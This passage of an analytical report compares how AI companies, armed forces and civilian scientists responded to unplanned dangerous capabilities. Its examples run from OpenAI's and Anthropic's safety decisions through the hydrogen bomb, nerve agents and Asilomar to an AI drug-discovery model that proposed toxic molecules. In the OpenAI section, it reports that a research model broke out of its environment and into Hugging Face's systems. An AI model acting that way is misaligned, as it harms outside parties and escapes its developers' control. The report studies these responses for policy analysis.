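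A rule like Intel's would not have saved Polaroid. Film was profitable and digital imaging was losing money, so ranking them by margin would have denied resources to the new business. Intel's own financial discipline later hurt it in a similar way. Rumelt cites its strict profitability criteria for new ventures and chief executive Paul Otellini's decision to turn down Apple's request to make the iPhone's processor. Ranking by profit favours a new activity only once it earns more than the old one. Many safeguards never will, because they use computing power and delay products. If an AI company allocated its computers by profit alone, capabilities that sell well would gain resources and safeguards would lose them.

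### Testing a cause with few cases

Anyone who studies only organisations that changed strategy can mistake a common event for a cause. Suppose that 80 of 100 organisations suffered an outside shock, and that 16 of those 80 then changed strategy, as did 4 of the 20 that had no shock. The rate of change was 20% in both groups, so the shock made no difference. Someone who looked only at the 20 organisations that changed would find that 80% had suffered a shock first, and might conclude that shocks cause change. Comparing the two rates requires data on the organisations that did not change.

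This error is easy to make with AI companies, because they announce new rules but rarely announce that a surprising result left the rules unchanged. Famous failures can also mislead. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) revisits the standard story that Kodak failed at digital photography because of inertia. Textbooks choose such companies because they failed, and readers then look for the flaw that made failure inevitable, without seeing the companies that had the same flaw and survived.

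When there are few cases to compare, a researcher can also ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. A useful counterfactual removes that cause and its consequences and holds everything else fixed. If Intel had had no margin rule, but the cheap Japanese chips, the growing market for microprocessors and the convertible factories had remained, mounting losses would probably still have driven it out of memory, only later. If Intel had kept the rule but Japanese firms had not cut their prices, DRAMs would have earned better margins and kept more of their factory space. The price cuts therefore had more influence on the direction of the change, and the rule on its timing and who made it.

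Intel could also have stayed in DRAM. Some of its engineers suggested building a modern $100 million DRAM plant, but its leaders decided against it. Rumelt thinks the plant would have earned little but kept Intel among the most efficient manufacturers. Leaving sooner would not necessarily have been better, since Burgelman thought the slow exit helped Intel avoid changing too fast.

Process tracing tests an explanation against the details of a single case, such as dates, minutes of meetings and drafts. Political scientists distinguish between hoop tests and smoking-gun tests. In a hoop test, the explanation almost requires the evidence, so its absence counts heavily against the explanation, but its presence proves little. For instance, a cause has to come before its effect, but many irrelevant events also come before it. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence would be very unlikely to exist unless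 the explanation were true. Finding it is close to proof, but failing to find it barely weakens the explanation, because most causes leave no such trace.

The figures below are invented. They illustrate how much each kind of test should change someone's confidence in an explanation they initially gave a 50% chance of being right.

| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the evidence if the explanation is right | 95% | 30% |
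| Chance of the evidence if it is wrong | 50% | 2% |
| Belief after finding the evidence | 66% | 94% |
| Belief after looking and not finding it | 9% | 42% |

The last row assumes that the researcher could have seen the evidence if it existed. Outsiders rarely see an AI company's internal messages, so the lack of a published document should lower their confidence by less than the table suggests.

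### Accident and capability at OpenAI

OpenAI began responding to the Hugging Face break-in only 18 days before its alarm about Astra. Both events came before most of its new rules, so both pass the simplest hoop test. The company also cited both.

The details of the new measures help to separate the two causes. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research tasks immediately after the incident, before the Astra result, so that result cannot have prompted the stop. The 30-minute rule also looks like a response to the accident, because it addresses the mistake staff made on 27 June. Better protection for Astra's weights fits the new capability, since a thief who copied Astra would get its hacking skills, while July's break-in did not involve stealing weights.

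The wider monitoring was probably more a response to the accident. OpenAI extended it to models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol only after the break-in, although their rating had not changed. Comparing the same company at the same capability level before and after the accident is the closest the public evidence comes to an experiment, though Astra arrived in between and may have made OpenAI more cautious about weaker models too.

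It is also hard to imagine the accident without the capability, since the research model could break into another company only because it was better at hacking than OpenAI had assumed. A fair counterfactual would keep the model's skill but put the model in a test environment it could not escape. OpenAI would have missed the most vivid sign of that skill. But it would still have tested Astra a few weeks later, and its Preparedness Framework would still have required safeguards during development. OpenAI would probably have tightened Astra's security anyway, but taken longer to do the same for weaker research models.

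Posen's account therefore explains much of what OpenAI did that summer, if a public failure counts as a defeat. But it doesn't cover the effect of the written threshold for Critical models, which gave the company a reason to act on a test result before Astra had harmed anyone. Part of the response was thus a deliberate strategy in Mintzberg and Waters' sense.

### Anthropic's decision without an accident

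Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April without any publicly known accident or government order. The theory that doctrine changes only after a defeat or an intervention therefore fails the hoop test in this case. The best-supported cause is the model's hacking skill, which Anthropic's own testers measured.

One could fairly defend Posen by arguing that the doctrine did not change, and that a company under no outside pressure made an exception and kept its rules, much as he would expect. Events in June weaken this defence. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, the company complied but still did not add a threshold for cyberattacks to its safety policy. However, one short order over a disputed jailbreak is a weak test of what sustained intervention would do, and the civilians Posen describes had lasting authority over their armed forces.

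Rosen's account fits the rewriting of Anthropic's policy in February better than it fits what happened in April. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change for a year, was a senior insider who reached a new view of the future without needing a disaster. The second half of Rosen's process is promotion, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published evidence that people who hold back a model or halt a training run are promoted faster as a result. The first frontier safety policy dates only from 2023, so it's too early to reject an explanation in which change takes a generation. Promotions over the next few years would help test it, especially those of staff who opposed a release that their managers wanted.

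Burgelman's account fits the order of events at both AI companies, which changed their working practice before their main safety policies. But senior people ordered the main changes at both companies, whereas at Intel middle managers moved the resources first and the leaders followed. Mythos Preview's hacking skill also wasn't an autonomous project, because it came with general training that the company was already paying for, and no team had to find spare resources for it.

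OpenAI's promised rewrite of its Preparedness Framework will be another test of whether official strategy follows practice, as it did at Intel. It will have done so if the new text mostly records the monitoring, isolation and review that research teams already carry out. If the text instead imposes demanding duties that no team has yet adopted, somebody with authority must have wanted them, and the drafts and their dates should help to show whether the pressure came from inside the company or from a regulator.

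## Did weapons that came out of other research change military doctrine?

AI safety policies are too new to show whether an unplanned capability permanently changes an organisation's strategy. Armed forces, however, have repeatedly gained new abilities from research that had another purpose or was run by another organisation, and historians can trace what they did over the following decades.

In the 1950s the US Air Force redesigned its long-range missile around a much lighter hydrogen bomb, and then slowly changed its view of nuclear war. Germany manufactured nerve agents that a chemist had found while looking for an insecticide, but never used them in battle. Scholars disagree about whether better missile accuracy changed American war plans or resulted from them.

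### A bomb approved before anyone could build it

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen (or thermonuclear) bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. American physicists had discussed the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since 1942, but had no workable design when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. According to a memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the US Atomic Energy Commission then reviewed its whole programme and asked its scientific advisers about the Super.

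The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. It thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, but that the bomb would serve mainly to destroy cities and their people. Six members wanted the United States to promise never to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join in such a promise.

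The committee also considered smaller hydrogen bombs and saw no chance that they would be an economical alternative to atomic bombs. Nine days before the committee issued its report, Oppenheimer had written to a colleague that he doubted anyone could get the Super to a target "except by ox cart".

The historians Galison and Bernstein describe how one member, Lee DuBridge, worked out the costs. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. DuBridge estimated that about thirty atomic bombs could do the job of one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would take materials and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs, so it would be at most about four times as economical (30/8). After allowing for other costs, he put the advantage at two to three times. He assumed that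 aircraft would carry the bombs and would need about the same escort in either case.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the US armed forces, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They thought finding out whether it worked would cost $100–200 million. President Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting.

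Truman was responding to a rival's progress and to pressure at home, not to a new American capability. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there was no clear technical programme at the time, and that new calculations made the existing plan look worse. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam conceived a hydrogen bomb design that worked. Bethe, who credited Teller, called it a discovery "for which you cannot plan".

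The 1951 hydrogen bomb design changed the minds of people who had opposed the bomb. Bethe had joined the work in 1950 hoping to prove that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, but once it looked possible, he thought the United States should have it first. Oppenheimer said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). Both men were speaking at a 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Oppenheimer was suspected of having obstructed the bomb, so he had a reason to stress his change of mind.

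Oppenheimer added that the new design left unsolved the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb. The design ended the argument over whether to build it but did not give the armed forces a doctrine for using it.

Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* later judged the committee's opposition "basically correct". But the committee was wrong about smaller hydrogen bombs, which soon transformed another weapon.

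### How a lighter warhead changed the missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that climbs above the atmosphere and falls on a target thousands of kilometres away. In January 1951 the Air Force hired the aircraft maker Convair to study one, later called Atlas. According to the Air Force's official history (Neufeld, 1990), Atlas had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles with a circular error probable of 1,500 feet, meaning that half the missiles should land within that distance of the target.

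Atlas was a low priority. The armed forces most wanted missiles that could shoot down Soviet bombers, and the Air Force was also developing two long-range winged missiles, Snark and Navaho. The command in charge of Air Force research wanted to build Atlas quickly, while headquarters staff in Washington preferred more study. They compromised in 1953 on a plan to put Atlas into service in 1965, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*.

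The first hydrogen bomb exploded on 1 November 1952 with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. It weighed 82 tons, which largely bore out Oppenheimer's doubt that such a bomb could reach a target except by ox cart. But bomb designers were already working on solid fuels that would remove the need for heavy cooling equipment.

In *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, Gainor (2011) describes how news of lighter bombs reached the missile programme. In March 1953 Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann told an Air Force advisory board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could have the force of a million tons of TNT. Bernard Schriever, a colonel who had come to talk about a bomber, realised that such a bomb would suit a missile. He visited von Neumann at Princeton in May, and Trevor Gardner, a civilian aide to the secretary of the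 Air Force, did the same twelve days later.

Gardner then set up an outside committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by von Neumann. It reported on 10 February 1954, two days after the research organisation RAND published similar conclusions. Both groups recommended a 1,500-pound warhead, and RAND estimated that the missile could shrink by 40%. The table's figures for the missile's size come from Schriever's later testimony to Congress, in which he compared what Atlas would have needed in 1951 with the missile that flew.

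| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead weight | 8,000 pounds | 1,500 pounds |
| Required accuracy | 1,500 feet | 2 to 3 nautical miles |
| Missile weight | About 1,000,000 pounds | About 250,000 pounds |
| Engines | 7 | 3 |
| Expected in service | 1965 | 1960 to 1962 |

A more powerful bomb can miss by more and still destroy its target. Time's *Missiles Away* explained that an ICBM no longer had to hit a one-mile "pickle barrel", because the new warhead would destroy a large city even if it landed outside that area.

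The new bomb explains only part of the relaxed accuracy requirement. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of a bomb's energy. The warhead that von Neumann predicted had about fifty times the energy of the atomic warhead first planned for Atlas, so its blast would reach about 3.7 times as far (the cube root of 50). His committee relaxed the requirement by a factor of eight to twelve, so it must also have accepted a lower standard than the Air Force had set in 1951. That earlier standard was probably stricter than an attack on a city needed.

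The Air Force approved the new programme on 19 March 1954, 37 days after the committee reported and a little over 16 months after the first hydrogen explosion. It gave Atlas its highest development priority on 14 May. The committee had relied on a forecast because it reported before the United States first tested a solid-fuelled hydrogen bomb, on 1 March. That bomb was nearly three times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and it contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and its crew.

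### Was the warhead enough?

Historians disagree about why the Air Force committed to ballistic missiles when it did. Edmund Beard gave most of the credit to the new Eisenhower administration's changes to the Defense Department. Gainor thinks the hydrogen bomb mattered more, and argues that weak warheads and technical obstacles explain the earlier delay better than airmen's attachment to their aircraft.

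Gainor's own evidence shows that a lighter warhead did not persuade the Air Force by itself. Officers in the research command were already planning around a 3,000-pound warhead in August 1952. In December an expert committee recommended that weight and suggested relaxing the required accuracy to one mile. The headquarters staff still chose a slow programme, and kept to it for more than a year after the first hydrogen explosion. The staff had good technical reasons for caution, since nobody yet knew how to stop a warhead from burning up as it fell through the atmosphere.

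Gardner broke the deadlock. The headquarters staff wanted the Air Force's own advisory board to review the missiles, but he got an independent committee and chose eminent members, partly in the hope that they could win over sceptical officers. Senior commanders also worried that the army would take over ICBMs if they resisted his plan. Gardner's role fits Posen's theory that civilians force armed forces to innovate. Schriever's role fits Rosen's rival theory about as well, because he was an insider who soon ran the programme.

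The light warhead made the change worthwhile because it made a smaller missile possible. Without it, Gardner could have offered the Air Force only a million-pound missile that had to land within 1,500 feet of its target. Gardner brought about the change in 1954, but the Air Force would probably have built a smaller missile a few years later without him.

Fear of the Soviet Union helped him. Von Neumann's committee said it was going ahead mainly because of concern about Soviet missiles, although it admitted that the intelligence was too limited for a firm estimate. Von Neumann wanted stronger language than his colleagues would accept, and added a personal statement of "grave concern".

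### From a new missile to a new doctrine

The Air Force changed its development programme much faster than its ideas about war. In 1952 its headquarters described missiles as just another type of weapon that existing offices could manage as usual. Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who headed the research command, objected that a weapon able to carry a hydrogen bomb over 5,000 miles required "a realignment of our thinking". Neufeld writes that the 1954 decision to speed up the Atlas missile forced the headquarters staff to re-examine its view.

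Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, called a reliable and accurate ICBM the "ultimate weapon", but for the time being he wanted missiles mainly to help bombers get through Soviet defences. This priority conflicted with official policy. A statement from Air Force headquarters, printed just before Schriever's article *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program* (1957), still described missiles as taking their place beside manned bombers.

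Budgets also slowed the programme. In December 1955 the government planned to deploy 120 missiles by January 1960, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. The Air Force later moved the date to March 1961, and in 1956 it cut 40 Atlas missiles from the plan to save money. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, officials drew up plans to speed the work up again. ICBMs did not become the main means of delivering nuclear weapons until the late 1960s, about fifteen years after the first hydrogen bomb test.

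The Air Force's bombers already existed to strike targets deep inside the Soviet Union, so the missile did not give it a new mission. But the missile undermined an assumption about how those bombers would survive, which was a change of premise in the terms used for AI safety policies. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954), a RAND paper written before the Air Force approved the new Atlas, concluded that the planned defences of American bomber bases would be entirely ineffective against ICBMs. RAND's missile report likewise discussed spreading out and reinforcing launch sites so that enough weapons would survive a first attack to strike back.

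### The nerve agents that Germany did not use

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was trying to make a pesticide in 1936 when he produced tabun, the first nerve agent. The Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons* gives this date, but *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* (2017) puts the discovery in late 1938. Tabun was far too poisonous for farming, and the company told the army about it.

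Germany then produced more than 10,000 tonnes of tabun in the second half of the Second World War, according to the University of Bristol. By 1943 it was forcing concentration camp prisoners to make it. German chemists discovered two more nerve agents, sarin and soman, but soman came too late in the war for production, according to OUPblog. Germany never used any of the three agents on the battlefield.

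Three of Hitler's closest associates, Martin Bormann, Joseph Goebbels and Robert Ley, advised him to use nerve agents, according to the International Churchill Society (2022). In May 1943 Hitler discussed chemical attacks on Soviet forces with Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and Otto Ambros of I.G. Farben. Ambros warned that the Allies could produce more chemical weapons than Germany. Hitler replied that this might be true of the older gases, but that Germany alone had tabun.

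Ambros later said he had answered that other countries probably knew about it too, because related research had been published. He was wrong, since the Allies learned of the German nerve agents only near the end of the war. Some writers therefore attribute Germany's restraint to his mistake.

Ambros's mistake probably mattered less than the fear of retaliation. The Allies had large stocks of older poison gases and the aircraft to drop them on German cities. Speer said after the war that sensible army people considered gas warfare insane because of American air superiority. Even if Hitler had known that only Germany had tabun, he would still have had to expect gas attacks on a population he could not protect.

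Poor preparation helps to explain why Germany did not use tabun early in the war, when it was stronger in the air and had less to fear from retaliation. It did not yet have large stocks, and by the time it had thousands of tonnes, it was losing control of its airspace. The military would have had to start planning well before the war to exploit the discovery. But lack of preparation cannot explain why Germany still did not use tabun after it had built up the stocks.

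Germany probably held back from using gas against the Allies because their air forces could retaliate. A popular explanation is that Hitler disliked gas because he had suffered a gas attack in the First World War, but this is hard to believe because his government murdered civilians with poison gas in its camps, where the prisoners could not retaliate. International law is not a convincing explanation either. Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, and then dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935–36 without the League of Nations stopping it.

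The nerve agents thus gave Germany a new stockpile without changing how it fought. Tabun could kill more people than the older gases, but Germany had held back from using gas because of what its leaders thought the enemy would do, not because the older gases were too weak. If they had come to expect something different from the enemy, Germany might have used gas.

### Did accuracy create the plan to strike missiles?

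Von Neumann's 1954 committee had allowed Atlas to miss by two or three nautical miles. A few years later, Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had sat on the committee, reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that self-contained guidance had already exceeded expectations and that an error of less than one mile was within sight. In test flights in 1959, Atlas missed by considerably less than the one nautical mile its developers expected.

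Such accuracy was more than an attack on a large city required. It mattered much more for an attack on the enemy's own missiles, which both superpowers came to keep in reinforced underground silos. Strategists call a plan to destroy the enemy's weapons counterforce. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, and its errors scatter evenly in every direction in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

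P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where CEP is the circular error probable. The following figures are illustrative. They assume a perfectly reliable warhead that destroys a silo within 1,000 feet.

| Circular error probable | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|
| 6,000 feet | 2% |
| 2,000 feet | 16% |
| 1,000 feet | 50% |
| 800 feet | 66% |
| 600 feet | 85% |

R grows only with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so halving the error helps as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful. An article in The New York Review of Books put the error of the Minuteman III, a later American ICBM, as low as 600–800 feet, and reported that improved guidance software would soon be installed in the missiles. New software could therefore make an existing missile noticeably more dangerous to silos.

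In 1978 the journalist Deborah Shapley called this process "technology creep". She argued that small technical gains, none of which looked like a major decision, had together changed nuclear doctrine. On her account, officials found themselves with missiles that could threaten silos and planned accordingly.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that missiles became more accurate because of institutional choices, as laboratories promoted better guidance, officers asked for it and governments paid for it year after year. He compared missiles with airliners, which used similar navigation instruments. Airlines had little use for ever greater accuracy, so manufacturers worked on cost and reliability instead.

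The history of Atlas gives each side some support. Its guidance exceeded the 1954 requirement, as Shapley would expect. But the Air Force had asked for an error of no more than 1,500 feet in 1951, when no ICBM existed, so its interest in accuracy came before the technology. It later moved Atlas from radio control to self-contained guidance, partly so that it could spread out the launchers. The improvement therefore depended on decisions that people made and funded, even though it looked automatic from outside.

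The order of events also counts against the strongest version of technology creep. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, publicly proposed aiming at Soviet forces instead of cities, well before American missiles had the accuracy of the Minuteman III. That accuracy therefore cannot have caused his proposal, but it could have made the strategy more realistic and so helped officials who favoured counterforce to win later arguments.

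By 1980 the two causes were difficult to separate. Another article in The New York Review of Books describes Presidential Directive 59, the secret nuclear strategy of that year, as based on both fear of Soviet accuracy and confidence in American accuracy. The United States was also planning the MX, a more accurate missile with up to ten warheads, and meant to move it around so that a Soviet attack could not destroy it. The fear may have been excessive. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how the Soviet build-up of the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable, and his title indicates that he thinks this feeling was mistaken.

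MacKenzie explains better where missile accuracy came from, but Shapley was right that gradual gains can escape political attention. No single test showed officials that their missiles had become a threat to silos, so it is impossible to say when the response lag began. AI developers who reassess a model only after a large gain face the same difficulty, because several small gains can add up to the same danger.

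### When a capability is enough by itself

| | Light hydrogen warhead | Nerve agents | Missile accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nuclear research, separate from the missile programme | Insecticide research | Many small improvements in guidance |
| Plan it disturbed | Slow development of Atlas, with service in 1965 | None, since Germany was not using gas in battle | Attacks on cities and other large targets |
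| Response lag | 16 months to a new programme, about 15 years to a new main weapon | About seven years or less to production, no change in use | No clear starting point |
| Depth of change | A new programme, then a new premise | A new stockpile | Counterforce plans became more realistic, cause disputed |

A new capability changed military plans fastest when it removed the main obstacle to something the organisation already wanted. The Air Force wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union, but heavy warheads had made missiles a poor way to do it. The light warhead removed that obstacle, though a determined official still had to overcome resistance. Tabun did not remove the main obstacle to gas warfare, which was the prospect of retaliation.

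Beliefs about the enemy influenced the outcome each time, and they were often based on weak evidence. American scientists had little evidence for the Soviet missile lead they feared, Ambros wrongly believed the Allies had nerve agents, and American strategists in the 1970s probably overestimated the Soviet threat to their silos. An organisation can respond to a capability that its rival lacks, and this error can lead to restraint as well as to an arms race.

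The rapid change in the Atlas programme is a poor guide to how AI developers will treat their safety policies. The light warhead let the Air Force do more of what it already wanted, whereas a dangerous capability in an AI model gives its developer a reason to release less or slow down. The Atlas case helps explain why a company quickly adopts a model that speeds up its own research. A company that holds back a model it could profitably sell is closer to the German case, in which leaders had the weapon but judged that using it would do them more harm than good.

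## How did scientists and governments respond when civilian research produced a dangerous ability?

Civilian researchers who find a dangerous ability were usually looking for something else and often have no use for the danger itself, so holding back should be easier for them than for armed forces, which look for new weapons. In biology, drug discovery and cryptography, some of these researchers did hold back within months. Governments took between two years and three decades to act, and some of the resulting rules are still unfinished.

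### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

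Within two years, biologists could copy pieces of DNA from almost any organism inside bacteria. They called the spliced molecules recombinant DNA, and some feared that a harmless microbe might acquire resistance to antibiotics or start making a toxin. In April 1974, Berg and seven colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and drafted an open letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. *Science* published the letter on 26 July. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

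The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under certain conditions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. Precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. The statement also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and postponing a few experiments. Protection was to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved.

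The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976, almost 23 months after the letter. NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them more easily. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their NIH funding. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, by the count in the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none passed.

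### Why the biologists could stop

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, attributes Asilomar's success mainly to timing and trust. The public learned of the danger suddenly, from the scientists who most wanted to do the experiments, and the scientists had a plan ready before opposition became entrenched. They also had a selfish reason to compromise, since outsiders might otherwise write the rules. More than a tenth of the people at Asilomar were journalists, who could report the disagreements as well as the conclusions.

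Berg was defending his own conference, but the structure of the field supports his account. One agency paid for most of the research, and only a few private laboratories used the technique. The letter asked for a pause in some experiments until a conference could be held, so nobody had to give up a career or a product. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, in which money and irreconcilable moral views played a larger part.

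Some scientists did consider the drawbacks of safety precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at an earlier meeting at Asilomar that precautions would leave money for fewer grants and delay progress against cancer, and that researchers who believed in their mission should accept some risk. He turned out to be closer to the truth about the danger than the people who called for a pause. Berg wrote in 2004 that researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. NIH relaxed its containment rules for *E. coli* in January 1979, about two and a half years after imposing them.

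### The question the organisers left out

Critics complained that the scientists at Asilomar discussed laboratory accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. Cobb shows that this was intentional. David Baltimore, opening the meeting for the organisers, said that the technique might be the most potent available for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. A working group had asked for an international treaty banning genetically altered microbes for any military purpose. Berg replaced its proposal with a vaguer statement that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

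Berg's defence is that the Asilomar meeting lasted only three days, and that gene therapy, modified crops and similar issues lay far in the future. This is a good answer for gene therapy and crops but not for weapons, because the Soviet Union had already started a programme to apply recombinant DNA to weapons, though the people at Asilomar did not know this.

A statement from Asilomar would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, which continued despite the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect a month after the conference. But the narrow agenda influenced who took part. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon American biological weapons, was not there. Neither was anyone from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists whose written submission most participants apparently threw away. The biochemist Erwin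 Chargaff later objected that NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the research.

### Mousepox

The next alarm came from researchers in Canberra who were trying to control Australia's mouse plagues by altering the mousepox virus to make mice infertile. They hoped one change would strengthen the animals' immune response, but it made the virus deadlier. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist mousepox, including some that had been vaccinated. Jackson, Ramshaw and colleagues published the result in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that someone might try something similar with a human disease.

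The US National Academies then asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to study how research could be misused. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2003), listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a microbe more virulent. The committee proposed building on the local committees that already checked recombinant DNA work, which had grown out of Asilomar even though Asilomar had excluded the question of misuse.

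In March 2004, the government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the committee's main proposal. The board first met in the summer of 2005 and could only advise. The government did not issue a government-wide policy on this kind of research until March 2012, eleven years after the mousepox paper, and only after two teams had caused a second alarm by making bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. The policy applied to 15 named microbes and toxins. Mousepox was not on the list, so an American laboratory could have repeated the Australian experiment without triggering the policy.

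The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, drops the earlier list and replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Two of the seven are enhancing an agent's harmful effects and making immunisation less effective, and the Canberra research did roughly both. Research that might produce such an outcome needs review by an independent body before it can receive federal money.

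The policy also requires a federally funded researcher whose work may have unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function research to halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failure to recognise an unanticipated danger can lead to a loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, so these researchers have less to gain from being slow to notice than Anthropic does. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for a new risk analysis starts only once the company itself has judged the risk to be much greater.

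Federal oversight still has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and few rules for privately funded work. The 2026 policy covers other research at institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding, but the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous research nationwide.

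The response has also been slow. President Trump ordered the new policy in May 2025, but Reason (2025) reported that its deadlines had passed by September with nothing published. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), research already flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The review body was due in October. The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, one in November and one in January 2027.

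Some experts worry that the new rules go too far and will weaken preparation for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The mousepox paper illustrates the difficulty, since it warned vaccine designers about a weakness but also revealed it to anyone who wished to exploit it.

NIH is also replacing the guidelines that descend from its 1976 rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all research with biohazards, whether or not it involves altered DNA, and to reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The public could comment until 19 October. The old framework has lasted fifty years, partly because Fredrickson made it easy to revise.

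### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to search for new medicines and screen out toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. The staff had never seriously considered the question, so they ran an experiment on their own computers, setting the software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

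In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described how a company's drug-discovery model designed toxic molecules when its users asked for them. They made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would work or could be manufactured. Making a weapon would also require obtaining the ingredients and producing the substance. Still, the users had changed only their request, not the model, so the result showed that a company could have a dangerous ability for years without knowing it.

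"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" withheld the molecules and the details of the method. It said the researchers' company would restrict access to the models it offered to others. It also recommended a code of conduct for the field, ethics training for students, and a hotline for reporting suspected misuse to the authorities. All of these measures depend on developers' willingness to cooperate. Restricting one company's software does little if others can build an equivalent from public data and open-source tools, as the researchers thought they could.

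Governments have been slower to act on the design of dangerous substances than on their manufacture. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether a person or a computer designed it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to study how AI might help people make chemical and biological weapons, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2026 policy on dangerous research prohibits purely computational work only if it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a researcher plans to make a dangerous organism that a computer has designed. It covers only living agents and toxins of biological origin, so it would not cover most of the molecules in the 2022 experiment.

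For now, White House policy sets up a group to monitor AI in biology but does not ban its use in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Separate rules cover turning a design into physical material. From July 2027, researchers funded by the NIH must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, under NIH guidance of 13 November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. The large AI developers had meanwhile set their own thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, which cover general-purpose models more than specialised drug-design software.

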